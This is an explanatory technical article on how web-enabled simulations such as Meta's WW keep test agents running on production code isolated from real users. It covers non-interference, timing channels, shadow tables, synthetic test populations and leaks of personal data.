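# Isolating test agents from real users when simulations run on production code

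## Simulations that run on production code

A web-enabled simulation (WES) simulates a community of users on a real software platform instead of on a model of one. Programs called test agents (bots in the Facebook papers) take the place of people. Each test agent has a test account on the platform, which it uses to post, search, send messages or make friend requests much as a person would. The platform's production code, the software that serves its real users, carries out these actions.

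The term comes from engineers at Facebook, now Meta. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, set out the general idea and described the company's own system, WW. When Facebook (2020) announced the project in July of that year, it explained that the name suggests a smaller version of the World Wide Web, or WWW. The paper's definition of a WES also requires isolation, which means that test agents cannot interact with the platform's real users or change what they experience.

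Most simulations start from a model. A traffic planner, for example, simulates cars on a simplified road network. Simulating Facebook that way would require a model of its infrastructure, which in 2020 had several hundred million lines of code. Engineers were making more than 100,000 changes to that code every week, so the model would begin to go out of date as soon as it was finished. When something went wrong in the simulation, someone would also have to work out whether the fault was in Facebook or in the model. If the simulation runs on production code instead, the faults it finds are in the code people use, and engineers can fix them.

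Running production code in a simulation isn't always worth the trouble. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service AI agents with simulated customers and a mock tool layer that answers the agent's calls to the bank's systems. Across four deployed versions, simulation scores correlated highly with production scores. Four versions is a small sample, but mocking the bank's systems makes sense there because only the agent is being tested. When engineers are testing the platform itself, a mock removes the code whose faults they are looking for.

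### Platform realism and end-user realism

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish two kinds of realism. Platform realism is the degree to which the simulation uses the real platform, and end-user realism is the degree to which the simulated interactions resemble those of real users. A WES has platform realism by definition, but it may not need end-user realism.

Test agents can find some bugs without behaving much like real users. Ahlgren and colleagues found bugs in Facebook's Messenger using a community of agents that regularly sent one another messages. The bugs caused drops in measures such as the number of messages sent, so the agents didn't need to converse like people. For a feature that the company has not yet released, nobody knows what realistic behaviour would look like. Simulating scams is harder because the scammer must behave reasonably like a real one and the targets must respond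 roughly as ordinary people would. Ahlgren and colleagues listed this among their open research problems.

### Social bugs

These simulations were built to catch a kind of fault that ordinary tests tend to miss. An end-to-end test follows a complete path through a system, such as logging in and then posting a photograph, usually with a single simulated user. Test designers avoid letting simulated users interact because interaction makes tests flaky, meaning that the same test can pass and then fail on the same code. The tests therefore miss faults that arise only when users interact, which Ahlgren and colleagues call social bugs. For example, a change to code, data or configuration may pass every conventional test and yet reduce the number of messages on the platform or markedly change a machine-learning classifier's results.

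Facebook analysed its most impactful production bugs and found that as much as 25% of them were social bugs. For at least 10% of those, engineers had a suitable automated oracle, a rule a program can use to decide whether a test has passed. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a WES could have checked automatically for about one in forty of the most impactful bugs in 2020. The 25% describes the size of the problem, not the share of bugs that WW could catch. Ahlgren and colleagues don't report how many bugs the percentages are based on.

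Test oracles are scarce partly because users want different things. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* that the correct outcome for one user may contradict the correct outcome for another. If a scammer's message reaches its target, the platform has worked for the scammer but failed the target. A test that follows only one user cannot represent this conflict.

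Social bugs also occur on TikTok. In *Agent for User*, Feng (2025) tested the app's multi-user features, such as live streams and voice calls, by giving each simulated user its own virtual device and its own LLM agent. The agents covered 75% of 24 multi-user tasks. After Feng integrated the method into TikTok's testing platform, it helped find 26 bugs in multi-user features.

### How WW works

In the 2020 design, each test agent acts through a test account on Facebook's real infrastructure. It calls Facebook's internal product libraries directly instead of tapping on a screen or sending HTTP requests as a browser or app would. This is more efficient but reduces platform realism, because the agent can't reach faults in the app's buttons or in the handling of web requests. Nothing below that level is simulated, so when one agent sends another a friend request or a message, the same back-end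 code, components and systems handle it as for anyone else. Every action and observation passes through a mechanism layer between the agents and the platform, and this layer can restrict them.

WW does not control the platform it runs on. Other engineers keep changing the code, and the social graph, the record of who is connected to whom, keeps changing. The platform may also cut a simulation short or give it different resources from one run to the next. A simulation that runs on a model does not have these problems.

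The agents choose their actions in different ways. The simplest pick at random from a fixed list, while others follow rules that engineers have written. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on the results, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn higher rewards.

Ahlgren and colleagues (2020) illustrate the design with a scam simulation, which in principle needs only two test agents. One plays the scammer and learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on how well it finds suitable targets. The other plays a potential target and follows rules that imitate how a target would probably behave. The engineers then vary the mechanism layer and measure how much each variation hinders the scammer. A successful variation might hide likely victims from scammers without needing a classifier that recognises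 scammers. The company kept the details of its real countermeasures secret. Because chance affects every run, WW can run many copies in parallel and average the results.

The published run loop is short. With the scammer in it, a run would go like this:

1. The ScriptRunner, the component that starts a simulation, sets up the environment and the monitoring.
2. A script creates the community: how many accounts there are, how they connect, and which agents take part. Here it creates a scammer and some targets.
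3. The ScriptRunner moves a virtual clock forward.
4. The next agent takes its action. The scammer might search for accounts or send a friend request, and the production back-end carries it out.
5. The monitor observes what happened and logs it. The scammer receives an observation and, sooner or later, a reward.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the run reaches its objective, which may be a length of time, a number of steps or a result such as a vulnerability that the agents have found.
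7. The ScriptRunner cleans up.

Running on the real platform complicates timing and clean-up. Virtual time can run faster than real time, but the agents can never act faster than the platform responds, and if they act very quickly they may cause race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. The owner of a model can simply discard it after a simulation, but WW's agents act through the same back-end as everyone else, so whatever they create there needs to be removed or kept out of real users' way.

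Tests also become less repeatable. *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2021) describes a suite of more than 40 tests that Facebook ran on WW itself whenever engineers proposed relevant code changes. About half of the tests were flaky in the more realistic online mode, a serious drawback in a system meant to tell engineers whether something has broken. None were flaky in an offline mode.

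### From prototype to working tool

In July 2020 Facebook described the WW project as "research-only", although the engineers had written in a paper earlier that year that WW already ran in continuous deployment, with alarms and engineers on call. Both were probably true, and the company was operating WW as a live system but not yet relying on its results. By 2021 *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins* described WW as a deployed twin of Facebook's platform that ran in tandem with it and helped to inform automated and partly automated decisions.

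The most concrete account of WW at work dates from the summer of 2022. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes using WW to test the systems that handle users' reports of harmful content. One test agent posts something, a second reports it, and a third plays the human reviewer. In one test, the first agent shares a live video, the second reports it for unauthorised sales, the third chooses "delete", and the test checks that the platform deletes the video. The report goes through the same reviewing pipeline as a real user's report.

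Tuli and colleagues derived these tests automatically from production logs. From about 3 million data points they constructed 2,464 candidate tests and kept 39, which passed 99.84% of the time on average. Much of that high pass rate is due to selection, because the final stage admitted only tests that had already passed more than 95% of the time in over 50 runs, while the candidates overall had passed about 31% of the time. The increase in coverage is better evidence that the method is useful. For the one reviewing tool the team examined, coverage of the types of violation that appear in production rose from an average of 3.5% with hand-written tests to 24.1%.

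*Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) gives the last detailed figures. Since 2022, Meta had been using WW to give test accounts a history by having them post, comment and message one another in simulation. Meta's automated app-testing tool then logs in through these accounts. The team compared them with blank accounts on ten builds of each of five apps from July and August 2023. The blank accounts exposed 260 distinct crashes and the accounts with a history exposed 560, or 115% more. Most of the increase came from Facebook for Android, where the count rose from 120 to 386. In the other four apps combined, it rose from 140 to 174, or about 24%. Both sets of accounts ran on real code, so the comparison shows that a history of interaction helps to find faults, but not how well a model of the platform would have done.

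By then Meta maintained 18 such populations with more than 86,000 test accounts. It also had a separate simulated world for manual testing, the Test Universe, where about 21,000 employees had taken over a test account by August 2023.

Little has been published about WW since 2024. In 2025 Harman and colleagues wrote that Meta had deployed tests that simulate "an entire interacting community of users", but did not name WW in that passage. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) lists "social level testing" among the methods that complement the company's unit tests, and cites the 2020 WES paper for it. So Meta very likely still runs WW or a system developed from it. Its current size and the kind of agents it uses do not seem to be public. Alshahwan and colleagues suggested large language models as a future way to generate the accounts' content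 and interactions, but no publication appears to establish whether Meta has done this.

### The problem that realism creates

Engineers have rewarded the scammer agent for finding people to deceive. In a model, an error in its programming would harm nobody, because the model contains no real people. In WW, the agent has an account on the same platform as real people, and its friend requests pass through the same code as theirs. Unless something stops it, the accounts it finds may belong to real people.

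A leak is any effect that crosses the boundary between the simulation and real users, in either direction. Engineers could rule out many leaks by replacing parts of the platform with stand-ins, but each replacement removes production code from the test, and with it the chance of finding a fault there. The separation has to hold at every service that stays real. Facebook stated in 2020 that its agents could not interact with real users or affect their experience. That is a strong claim for a system that shares its code with the real platform, and whether it holds depends on what the separation covers and on the parts that enforce it.

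## What isolation has to guarantee

Facebook's claim that its test agents could not affect real users is hard to check because it doesn't define what counts as an effect. A friend request from a test agent surely counts. A view count that is one too high probably does too, but people may disagree about a page that loads a millisecond late. To check the isolation, engineers need a list of things that must not happen and a rule for deciding whether an agent caused one of them.

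### Four requirements

The 2020 paper by Ahlgren and colleagues contains such a list, though a brief one. It comes to four requirements:

1. Test agents and real users must not interact in unexpected ways.
2. The engineers must control what agents read. An agent may read real users' information and react to it only if it cannot take any actions.
3. Agents must not distort production monitoring and metrics, the measurements that show the company how its platform is doing.
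4. Agents must not endanger the platform's reliability by crashing it or using up its computing resources.

On reliability, Ahlgren and colleagues write only of the need to "reduce the risk". Facebook went further in its announcement later that year, ruling out any impact on real users' experience. A crash would be such an impact, so the company promised the public more than its engineers had set out to guarantee. Even the rule about contact allows some interactions, since it covers only "unexpected" ones.

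The reading requirement is the loosest. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook details the AI simulation tool it built* (2020), WW's agents interacted only with one another, except that read-only agents had "privacy-preserving" access to the real Facebook. "Privacy-preserving" could mean anything from hiding people's names to showing the agents only public posts.

### Non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users non-interfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. They model a system as a machine with a state. User commands can change the state, and the state determines what each user sees.

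For a WES, the property is:

$$\mathrm{out}(\mathrm{run}(w),\, r) = \mathrm{out}(\mathrm{run}(\mathrm{purge}_B(w)),\, r) \quad \text{for every history } w \text{ and every } r \in R$$

- $w$ is a history, a finite sequence of inputs in the order in which the platform received them. Each input is a pair: a user and the command that user gave.
- $B$ is the group of test agents, $R$ is the group of real users, and $r$ is any one real user.
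- $\mathrm{purge}_B(w)$ is what remains of the history after deleting every input that came from a member of $B$.
- $\mathrm{run}(w)$ is the state the platform reaches if it starts from its initial state and carries out the inputs in $w$.
- $\mathrm{out}(s, r)$ is what the platform shows user $r$ when it is in state $s$.

After any history of inputs, a real user must see exactly what they would have seen if the platform had never received the agents' inputs.

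This guarantee is demanding because it applies to every possible history. One bad history disproves it, even after a thousand clean simulation runs. Agents can still attempt forbidden actions. In Goguen and Meseguer's model, a command that a user has no permission to give can leave the state unchanged, so deleting it from the history changes nothing.

*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) lists several equivalent forms of the property. In one, real users must see the same thing after any two histories that differ only in what the agents did. This form suits a platform that always has some test agents, because engineers can compare busy agents with idle ones and don't need a platform without agents.

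The formula's guarantee depends on how $B$, $R$ and $\mathrm{out}$ are chosen. If $B$ contains the agents but not the script that creates their accounts, the accounts survive the deletion. The formula would then hold even if a real user found a test account in a search, because the account would appear in both histories. Real users don't see the company's internal dashboards, so an agent could distort the metrics there without violating the formula, unless the engineers include the production dashboards in $R$ as if they were users. Swapping $B$ and $R$ expresses a complete ban on reading, because an agent must then see what it would have seen if real users had never done anything.

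The simulation is supposed to affect real users eventually, because engineers use its results to improve the platform. The formula allows this as long as a person makes the change. An engineer's code change counts as the engineer's input, so it stays in the history when the agents' inputs are deleted. But if a command automatically releases whichever setting did best in the simulation, deleting the agents' inputs may change what it releases, in which case the formula fails. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives a version for such cases, in which one group may affect another only through an approved intermediary, which here would be the engineers' review. Ahlgren and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Facebook, where automated tools recommended changes and developers decided which to accept.

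#### Checking single steps

Nobody can try every history. Rushby therefore proves an "unwinding theorem", a version of an earlier result by Goguen and Meseguer, which reduces the property to conditions on single steps. Engineers first decide, for each real user, which states of the platform count as looking the same to that user. They then check three conditions:

- If two states look the same to a user, any command from that user gives the same result in both.
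- If two states look the same to a user, they still look the same after the platform carries out the same command in both, whoever gave it.
- A command from a test agent never changes how the state looks to a real user.

If all three hold, so does non-interference, for every history.

The condition about carrying out the same command in both states catches delayed leaks. Suppose an agent's command changes a hidden score that the platform uses to rank posts. Nothing changes on the screen of a real user, Ann, so an engineer might assume the states before and after the command look the same to her. That night the platform rebuilds her feed and puts the posts in a different order than it would have with the old score. The same rebuild gives Ann different feeds from the two states, so the engineer has to count the score as part of what she can see.

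Services that pass this check separately may still leak when combined. Mardziel (2007) notes in a thesis on non-interference that two secure programs can combine into an insecure one. Proofs also take a lot of work. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that the proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had grown to well over a million lines. Facebook's platform is vastly larger, so the formula is more useful there for judging particular cases than as a theorem to prove.

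### Three cases

#### A friend request

Suppose Ann posts a photograph, a test agent sends her a friend request, and her friend Ben comments on the photograph. Without the agent's input, the history contains only Ann's post and Ben's comment. Ann sees a friend request in the first history but not in the second, so the agent has interfered with her, even if she declines the request and the agent was not designed to harm her. A simple remedy, in principle, is for the platform to refuse any request from a test account to a real one, so that Ann sees the same thing in both histories.

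#### A view that leaves a trace

An agent can interfere with Ann just by reading her post. The platform counts views, so she sees 41 where she would have seen 40.

Engineers cannot isolate test agents just by limiting them to read-only requests. HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages, classes such requests as "safe", but MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that a server may still log them or keep statistics about them. The HTTP standard gives an example, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, in which selecting an advertisement sends a "safe" request that charges the advertiser's account. The request still counts as safe because the person who clicked did not ask for the charge and so is not responsible for it. Isolation has to prevent the charge anyway, because a real advertiser would pay for a test agent's click.

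Ahlgren and colleagues separate actions, which may change the platform's state, from observations, which do not. When something that looks like an observation also changes the state, they split it in two. For example, reading a message may update a notification to show that the recipient has read it. So they treat getting the message as an action, which happens once, and reading its contents as an observation, which the agent can repeat without side effects.

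The same split applies to viewing Ann's post. Recording the view is an action and fetching the text is an observation, so the mechanism layer can allow the fetch and block the recording. This somewhat reduces platform realism, because the simulation no longer runs the code that counts views.

The split also has to be kept up to date. Suppose a developer adds a feature that tells people who recently viewed their posts, and puts it in the code that fetches a post. Fetching a post is now an action, even though nobody has changed the mechanism layer. On a platform whose code changes constantly, this is probably the easiest way for a sound split to become unsound.

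#### A slow server

In the last case, thousands of agents search the platform at once, and Ann's page takes three seconds to load instead of one but is otherwise identical. If $\mathrm{out}$ describes only what is on the screen, the formula holds even though the agents have slowed her page. To count the delay as interference, the engineers have to include the page's arrival time in $\mathrm{out}$. Every other delay, however small, then counts too, and the formula becomes almost impossible to satisfy.

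### Why shared hardware needs a tolerance

If a server handles one request at a time and Ann's request arrives while it is busy with an agent's, hers has to wait. Gong and Kiyavash (2014) studied queues of this kind in *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers*. In their setting, an attacker shares a server with a user and tries to work out from his own delays when the user is sending requests. They conclude that such leaks are "inevitable" if the server never sits idle while a request is waiting.

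One measure of the leak is the share of the information in the user's pattern of requests that the best possible attacker can recover. If the server always works on the longer queue, the attacker recovers all of it. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, the attacker recovers nearly all of it from a user who sends few requests. If the server reserves alternate time slots for the attacker and the user but lets each use slots the other leaves empty, the attacker recovers about half. The leak disappears only when the server leaves unused slots empty.

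In a WES, the agents cause the delays and real users feel them, but the choice is the same. Strictly reserved slots would keep the agents from ever slowing Ann down, but she would always have to wait through their empty slots, even when no simulation was running.

Programs that share hardware can also affect each other's timing. Operating systems can keep one program from reading another's memory, and *Time Protection* (2018) treats that part of isolation as solved, but not the part that concerns timing. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) gives an example from Apple's machine-learning processor. A program's calls took a median of 153 microseconds when it ran alone and about 355 when a second program kept the processor busy, although neither could read the other's data.

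Software barriers provide only partial isolation. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports that stronger isolation between programs weakens the timing signal without removing its cause. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), separate user accounts did not stop the interference, but separate memory controllers almost eliminated it. Separate hardware works, but the more hardware engineers separate, the less of the real platform the agents run on.

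As of 2023, formal proofs did not cover this problem. The seL4 proofs left out timing. Buckley and colleagues set out to extend them to timing, but only for a single-core computer, and they excluded shared interconnects and memory controllers, both of which are common in data centres.

Strict non-interference is therefore the wrong target for timing. It would forbid delays of a few microseconds that no user could notice, and meeting it would mean giving up the shared infrastructure that makes a WES worth running. The sensible replacement has two parts. What real users see must be exactly the same with and without the agents, and how quickly they see it may differ by no more than a stated amount:

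$$T(w) \le T(\mathrm{purge}_B(w)) + \delta$$

Here $T$ is a measure of how long real users wait, such as the loading time that 99% of their pages stay under, and $\delta$ is the extra delay the company will accept, perhaps ten milliseconds. The company might set a similar limit on failed requests. Ahlgren and colleagues imply a tolerance when they write of reducing risk, but they give no figure, so nobody can tell whether the platform meets the requirement.

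Engineers can also choose how much sharing to allow. *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (2013) derives adjustable policies between two extremes, first-come-first-served queues and reserved slots.

Limiting delay protects Ann's experience but doesn't stop information from leaking. In Gong and Kiyavash's worst case, a delay of one time slot per request reveals the user's whole pattern of requests. This leak matters little when the agents follow simple rules and nobody is looking for the signal, but it matters more if an agent might try to use it.

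Some delay for real users may be tolerable, but test agents should never contact them. If one friend request in a million gets through, a real person has still received it. Engineers can block such requests completely, whereas they cannot eliminate delay.

### Three kinds of agent

Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish agents by their access to the platform's state. A read-only agent can observe the state but cannot act. A writer agent can act, and so may change the state it acts on. A fully isolated agent can neither read nor write any state that would affect real users' experience.

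| | Contact with real users | Reading real users' data | Production metrics | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | None, if no read hides a write | Possible, so it needs limits | Distorted unless the platform can tell agents apart | Within a tolerance |
| Writer | Possible unless something confines its actions | Possible, so it needs limits | Distorted unless the platform can tell agents apart | Within a tolerance |
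| Fully isolated | None | None that affects users | Distorted unless the platform can tell agents apart | Within a tolerance |

Read-only agents resemble the users whom Goguen and Meseguer call "invisible", who can see without being seen. Ahlgren and colleagues would therefore let them work on real platform data. But getting a message is an action, so a read-only agent can't open an unread one. These agents are better suited to jobs like searching the real network for posts that break the rules.

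Hiding an agent from real users does not protect the privacy of the people it watches. Goguen and Meseguer's model can limit what the agent learns about them by letting information pass between two groups only through specified commands. For example, an agent might receive posts only through a command that removes the writers' names. Their approach does not cover inference, however, so an agent that reads enough harmless items may be able to work out something nobody meant to reveal.

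Full isolation comes closest to complete separation, which in Goguen and Meseguer's sense means that nothing flows in or out. Ahlgren and colleagues' definition is slightly weaker because it covers only state that would affect real users' experience. Agents isolated this way still use the same servers as real users and leave traces in the same logs, so metrics and reliability need separate protection.

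Most of WW's work needs agents that write. The scammer, for example, has to send friend requests, and its targets have to answer them. Whether a writer agent is safe depends on the rules that restrict its actions and on which accounts it can reach. A synthetic population is a set of test accounts connected only to one another. If an agent can reach only those accounts, Ahlgren and colleagues expect that it can be fully isolated and still do anything a user can do, without extra restrictions in the mechanism layer.

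## Where the simulated world is kept

Test agents need data to act on, such as accounts, friendships, posts and messages, and where engineers store it largely determines how far a mistake can spread. Ahlgren and colleagues name two ways to isolate agents: a "sandbox" copy of the platform, or constraints on what agents can do on the live one. Other companies run tests on the live servers but have them write to separate "shadow" tables. Agents that only read can also work on the real data.

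| Where the state is | Shared with real users | What could leak | Main cost | Realism lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Sometimes the outer network | Real data copied into it | Hardware, and staff to keep it current | Live load, and changes the copy has not yet received |
| Shadow tables | Servers and code | Writes that go to the wrong table | Changing every service that stores data | Little, until the tables drift apart |
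| Synthetic population | Servers, code and tables | Contact between test accounts and real ones | Generating and maintaining accounts | The scale and variety of real users |
| Real data, read-only agents | Servers, code and data | Personal data, and reads that hide writes | Limits on what agents read | All interaction |

### A full copy of the platform

A full copy is a second set of servers and databases running the same code. If an agent in the copy sends Ann a friend request, the request goes to her record in the copy's database, and the real Ann sees nothing. This is the strongest separation of the four, as long as the copy can't send email or call other outside services.

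Alibaba Cloud's *Core elements for online stress testing* (2025) describes a copy of the production environment for load tests, which measure how much traffic a system can take. The copy should have at least 25% of production's back-end capacity and the same database configuration. Engineers fill it with more than half a year of business records, after masking the sensitive parts. The copy still shares its outer network layers, such as firewalls and load balancers, with production. Alibaba Cloud considers the design simple and its risks easy to control, but expensive.

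Much of the expense of a separate test environment is staff. Zhou, writing on Alibaba Cloud's blog, describes a customer that needed more than 50 people for about four months to maintain one. Once the customer tested in production instead, five people did the job in about a month. Alibaba Cloud sells tools for testing in production, so the comparison probably overstates the savings.

A copy can also be small and temporary. *AIM* (2026) describes a system that automatically adds indexes to databases to speed up searches. A tool called MyShadow makes a temporary copy of a database and replays production traffic against it, so that engineers can catch slowdowns before a new index reaches a sensitive system. MyShadow can sample the data and traffic to save money.

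A replay can't take the place of a simulated community, because its requests are fixed in advance and won't change if engineers alter how friend requests work. It also doesn't reproduce load perfectly, partly because the logs typically record times only to the second, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Traffic playback and stress testing report*.

For a WES, the larger problem is that copies go out of date. Facebook's code changes so fast that engineers would have to update a copy constantly. Ahlgren and colleagues considered making a separate version of the platform to try out new privacy restrictions, but preferred the "light touch" of adjusting the mechanism layer. Even so, they describe WW as the most computationally intensive form of testing Facebook had.

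### Shadow tables on shared services

The Chinese retailer Alibaba turned to shadow storage after problems during its annual Double 11 sale in 2012. When the sale opened at midnight, many systems performed worse than expected, and customers who saw error pages abandoned their carts. Zhang (2018) explains in *Enhancing Capacity Planning Through Full-scale Stress Testing* that Alibaba's estimates had treated each machine separately and neglected how the whole system would respond.

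The company began rehearsing the entire sale on its production systems, at more than 10 million requests per second. Its engineers copy online data, remove sensitive information and generate simulated requests from the rest. Each request carries a tag, and any data it writes goes into a separate shadow area. The rehearsals uncovered more than 700 issues in their first year.

Apache ShardingSphere's *Shadow* documents one way to do the routing. ShardingSphere is open-source software that sits between an application and its databases. When the application stores a new order, ShardingSphere takes these steps:

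1. It reads the instruction and works out which table the order belongs in.
2. It checks whether that table is on the engineers' list of shadowed tables.
3. If so, it checks whether the instruction meets a rule that identifies tests.
4. If both checks succeed, it sends the instruction to the shadow database. Otherwise it sends it to the production database.

If a developer adds a table for discount coupons and forgets to put it on the list, a test that issues a coupon will write it to the real table, even if the request carries the correct tag. A safer router would fail closed, which means blocking an action when it can't tell whether the action is allowed. ShardingSphere could block a tagged request like this one, but not an untagged one, which would look just like a real customer's. Shadow storage therefore depends on every service passing the tag along.

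Routing can also fail when the tags are correct. The developer terrymanu, replying to a bug report, confirmed a design flaw in ShardingSphere that appeared when engineers combined shadowing with sharding, which splits a database into several parts. Sharding could change the database's name, and the software then couldn't identify the matching shadow database.

The shadow tables must also keep the same structure as the real ones. ShardingSphere holds separate descriptions of its production and shadow databases and, as terrymanu explained in another reply, does not synchronise them automatically. Alibaba Cloud offers a tool that creates shadow tables from the structure of the real ones, either once or on a schedule. If a developer adds a column to a real table between runs of the tool, the shadow table may lack that column, and a test may then fail for a reason that would not affect customers.

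Engineers can put the shadow tables in a separate database or in the production database. Zhou considers the separate database safer but less faithful to live conditions. Putting the tables in the production database takes more skill, because engineers have to trace each request through the whole system and be able to recover the data after an error. Alibaba Cloud also describes a version without shadow tables, in which test accounts write to the real tables and engineers clear the results afterwards. Real users may see the test records before they are cleared.

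Shadow storage suits load tests better than simulated communities. A load test mostly needs somewhere to put its writes, but agents on a social platform also have to read one another's writes through search, news feeds and notifications. Each of those services may keep its own store, which would need its own shadow. A service without a shadow store might hide an agent's post from the other agents or show it to real users.

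### A synthetic population on the live platform

Test agents' accounts are stored in the same tables as real users' accounts. WW uses the platform's own privacy rules, together with the mechanism layer, to keep the two groups apart. A real user doesn't see a test agent's posts for much the same reason that she doesn't see a stranger's private photos.

Using the privacy rules to isolate agents saves Meta from building a second platform. But Ahlgren and colleagues also propose using WW to find faults in those rules, by training agents to try to reach one another's private photographs. An agent that finds such a fault may also have found a gap in its own isolation, so the mechanism layer has to keep agents isolated even when the privacy rules fail.

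#### The Test Universe

Meta's Test Universe, which opened to employees in November 2022, is the most fully described synthetic population. By August 2023 it contained 82,177 test accounts and no real ones. Alshahwan and colleagues compare it to a "second life" version of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Test Universe runs on WW, so employees who try out new features there are using production code.

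Each account has a persona, a group of settings for how often it posts, comments or uses other features. Once a day, a program called the Populations Manager has the accounts generate new content according to their personas. They also like one another's posts and exchange messages, so their histories grow as real users' do. The daily run matters partly because some content expires, and without it testers would soon have no Facebook Stories to look at.

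The accounts fall into three pools:

- **Claimed:** each account belongs to one employee, who controls its settings and uses it as a second self.
- **Unclaimed:** these accounts keep acting on their own, so that they already have a history when an employee takes one over.
- **Unclaimable:** these are bots that no employee can take as a main account, though employees can direct them, for example to send their main account a message.

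By August 2023, over 21,000 employees had claimed an account. When an employee claims one, the Populations Manager adds their teammates' test accounts as its friends. It also tries to keep a fixed ratio of unclaimed to claimed accounts, because employees can't change the settings of a colleague's account and need enough unclaimed ones to shape the network around their own.

Meta employees using the simulated world grew tired of random synthetic content even when it resembled real posts, so the company let them choose topics that interested them. It also added a switch to the Facebook interface that lets employees move between a personal account and a test account in one click.

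Human error is probably most likely when employees switch accounts. An employee who forgets which account is active could post a test message to real friends. Employees can also choose specific content for their test accounts, and separating the accounts would not stop them from pasting in a real person's photograph.

The Test Universe also has a small population. Meta's apps had over 2 billion daily users, about 24,000 for each Test Universe account. No post there can reach a million people, so tests there are unlikely to expose faults that appear only at that scale.

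#### Why isolated accounts need a history

A new test account is easy to isolate because it has no friends or messages, but it tests an app poorly. The experiment above that compared crash counts for blank accounts and accounts with a history also measured how much of each app each kind reached.

Sapienz, Meta's automated app-testing tool, logged in through an account, then repeatedly looked for things to tap or scroll and chose one until its budget ran out. It made 2,000 runs on each build, using the same algorithm and infrastructure for both kinds of account. Meta estimated code coverage from small probes in the apps' code and counted the endpoints reached, which are points of entry into an app that typically correspond to screens.

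Alshahwan and colleagues report that, besides finding 115% more faults, accounts with a history increased code coverage by 38% and endpoint coverage by 61%. The coverage figures, unlike the fault figure, are somewhat generous because they include what only the accounts with a history reached but don't subtract what only the blank accounts reached. By the paper's totals, the number of probes reached rose from 3,426 to 4,578, or 34%, and the number of endpoints from 1,127 to 1,718, or 52%.

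The blank accounts had some advantages. They reached the screens that introduce new users to the app, and they found settings deep in the menus more easily because there were fewer other things to tap. They sometimes found a crash sooner in a single build, but over all ten builds they found no crash that the other accounts missed.

Code coverage rose by only 15% in Messenger for Android, while endpoint coverage rose by 74% in Facebook for iOS. Alshahwan and colleagues think Messenger gained less because it has fewer features, and warn that the results may differ for apps that keep little information about their users. There is strong evidence that tests of a social platform will miss many faults if they run in an isolated world that starts empty.

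Tests also use up an account's history. After enough tests, an account has opened all its messages and has no notifications left to read. Meta therefore retires each account in the Sapienz populations after a fixed number of tests and creates new ones, so a synthetic population needs upkeep for as long as the company uses it.

### Real data and one-way feeds

Letting agents read real histories avoids the work of generating imitations. *Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation* (2016) describes a way to do this for software that searches for fixes to its own faults. A sandboxed duplicate of the application receives copies of real users' requests and reads production data through a read-only database connection.

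Enforcing the limit at the database is safer than relying on the application not to write. If the code that fetches Ann's post also tries to record a view, the database rejects the write and her count stays the same. But under this limit, the agents can't form a community.

A one-way feed gives agents real content and still lets them interact with one another. *BotVerse* (Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation whose agents, run by large language models, read live posts from the social network Bluesky but act only in a separate environment. Each agent samples the Bluesky stream and responds according to its persona and its memory of earlier posts. The memory favours posts that are recent or have many likes and reposts. The agent's responses go into BotVerse's own database, where only other agents can reply.

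The demonstration had 500 agents, of which 350 were sceptical of disinformation and 150 spread it. The 150 made up deceptive stories about topics trending on Bluesky, liked and reposted the stories, and argued with sceptics in the replies. Running this on Bluesky itself would have deceived people who had not agreed to take part.

Nothing the agents write reaches Bluesky, so BotVerse comes close to non-interference in the outward direction. This isolation makes the platform less realistic. BotVerse runs its own simulation engine instead of Bluesky's production code, so it is not a WES and can't find faults in Bluesky. Its agents also react to real people but get no reactions back.

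The one-way feed protects Bluesky's users from contact but brings their words into the agents' prompts and memories. If a user deletes a post, a copy may remain in the simulation. The invented stories may also be about real people, which would matter if researchers later published the agents' output.

### Personal data that flows inward

Copying a customer record into a simulation leaks real data into it, even if no agent ever contacts the customer. Engineers may copy records to fill a test database, derive tests from logs, or train agents to imitate real users.

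Meta avoids the first of these. Alshahwan and colleagues write that, for privacy reasons, testers can't get realistic user data by observing production. Yet Meta derived the tests that Tuli and colleagues describe from production logs. The two practices are compatible if the tests keep only the pattern of events. To recreate a report about a live video, for example, a test needs the type of content, the reason for the report and the reviewer's decision, but not the video or anyone's name.

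A test copy of real customer data can be breached, as happened to the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi. According to Lexxion, Digi had a technical problem in April 2018 and copied about a third of its customer data into a separate test database. In September 2019 an ethical hacker broke into that database and told the company, which reported the breach. The data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority found that Digi had kept identifiable data for almost a year and a half without a purpose, and that its failure to delete the database had allowed the breach.

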